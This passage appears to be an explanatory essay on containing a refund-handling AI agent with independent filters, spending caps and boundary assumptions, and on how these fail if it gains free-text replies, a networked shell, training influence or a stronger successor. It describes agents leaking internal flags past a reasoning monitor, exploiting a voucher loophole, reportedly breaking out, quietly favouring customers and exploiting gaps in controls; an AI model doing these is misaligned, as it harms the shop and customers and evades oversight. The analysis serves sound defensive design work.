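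If the shop runs four copies of the agent, they must share one running total. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes the alternative of a fixed quota for each copy, here $1,250, but then a copy that reached its quota could not use what the others had left. The shop also cannot rely on a low Stripe balance to limit refunds, because when the balance runs out, Stripe holds card refunds as pending and pays them when more money arrives.

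The $5,000 limit resets after each review, and a reviewer may not recognise a false complaint. The Instagram takeovers began around 17 April, and Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) dates their discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. If the shop's reviewer signed off every day and took that long to notice a problem, the shop could lose $220,000. A second cap of $60,000 a month, just above ordinary spending, would limit the loss over those dates to $120,000.

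### The true state and the boundary

Stripe provides an independent record of refunds. It sends a notice whenever someone creates or changes a refund, and the shop can verify that the notice came from Stripe. The accounts department's software compares these notices with the filter's running total. For edits, the shop uses the database's change log, which the agent cannot alter.

The filter must also take its facts from these records, not from anything the agent has read, because a customer might falsely write that a manager has already approved a refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' calls against formally verified rules, uses a snapshot of the company's data and a journal of earlier events, and does not count text in tool outputs as evidence. It also blocks the action when a record is missing. Otherwise, under a rule such as "nobody has refunded this order", losing the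 refund record could allow a second refund. Stripe says customers see a refund about five to ten business days later, so some may ask again in the meantime.

The limits also depend on these assumptions about the boundary:

- Only the filter holds the key to the Stripe account, and the agent has no access to the filter's machine.
- The shop's login system identifies customers correctly.
- The shop has listed every program that reacts to a refund or to one of the three fields.
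- Stripe's refund service keeps working as it does now.

The third is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the marketing department automatically sends a $20 voucher after every refund. One hundred refunds of $50 would add $2,000 to the loss. But if there were enough eligible orders, a policy that exploited the vouchers could make 2,000 refunds of $2.50, which would stay within the $5,000 cap and trigger $40,000 in vouchers. The shop can switch off vouchers for the agent's refunds, or cap the number of refunds at 100 a day as well as their total value.

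### The verdict

The shop can ignore the model's internals if it can afford to lose $5,000 between reviews and $60,000 in a month. Under the listed assumptions, refunds cannot cost the shop more than that whatever policy the agent follows, the agent cannot send customers' data out, and staff can correct almost every wrong edit.

The shop should still test how well the agent judges complaints. If one refund in ten were wrong, the shop would lose about $180 a day. It can measure the error rate by checking a sample of decisions, again without reading the agent's internals.

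### If the agent may write free text to customers

The blockable-harm condition fails because a filter cannot reliably recognise a harmful sentence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated refund case in which a support agent told a customer that her profile contained internal notes about her past refund behaviour. The agent had just reminded itself not to reveal the internal flags, so a monitor checking its reasoning for bad intentions might have found nothing wrong.

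The spending cap would no longer limit the shop's losses either, because the agent can promise money in a message without using the refund tool. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline had no such policy, but a Canadian tribunal held it liable in 2024. If the shop's agent promised $200 to each of 60 customers in a day, the shop might owe $12,000.

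The simplest fix is to return to approved messages, with the shop's software filling in the order number and amount. If a case needs anything else, the agent can draft a reply for staff to check and send. A language model could screen the messages instead, but the errors Ray measured in such judges suggest that some harmful messages would get through.

### If it gains a command line with network access

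The environment model is no longer sound, because nobody can list everything a command might do. The agent could send customer records anywhere or attack another company, and no refund cap limits that harm. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

The easiest fix is to find out why the agent needs the command line and give it a narrower tool. If it needs to track parcels, the tool can accept an order number, look up the tracking number in the shop's records, and return the courier's delivery status. This way, the agent never chooses what leaves the network. If it needs to run code, it can do so on a separate machine with no network connection, customer data or passwords.

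### If its outputs train another model

Suppose the shop uses a year of the agent's decisions, about 22,000 refunds, to train a model that decides which customers may pay by instalments. If the agent has quietly favoured some customers, the new model may learn to do the same. Overseers would not see this harm in the refund records, because it would appear months later in a different system. Screening the data is not enough, because data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

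If the new model only issues refunds behind the same filter, the shop doesn't need to change anything to limit its refund losses, because the existing limit applies whatever policy the model follows. For instalment decisions, the easiest fix is to train on staff decisions. The cases that the agent passes to staff are unsuitable because the agent chose them. The shop can instead send a random tenth of complaints to staff before the agent sees them, which gives about 3,650 decisions a year.

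### If a much stronger model replaces it

The arithmetic and the $5,000 cap do not change. The condition in doubt is the stable boundary, because a stronger model may find a route that earlier models missed, such as the vouchers.

The easiest fix is to retest the boundary before the switch, which is practical because the agent's tools are narrow. With 2,000 open orders and 5,000 possible amounts, the shop could try every refund call in under three hours on a test copy that handles 1,000 calls a second. This would not test sequences of calls, so the shop should also let the new model use the copy to look for gaps in the boundary.

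A stronger model may also be better at choosing false complaints that look true to the reviewer. That would make a loss of $60,000 in a month more likely, but it would not raise the limit.
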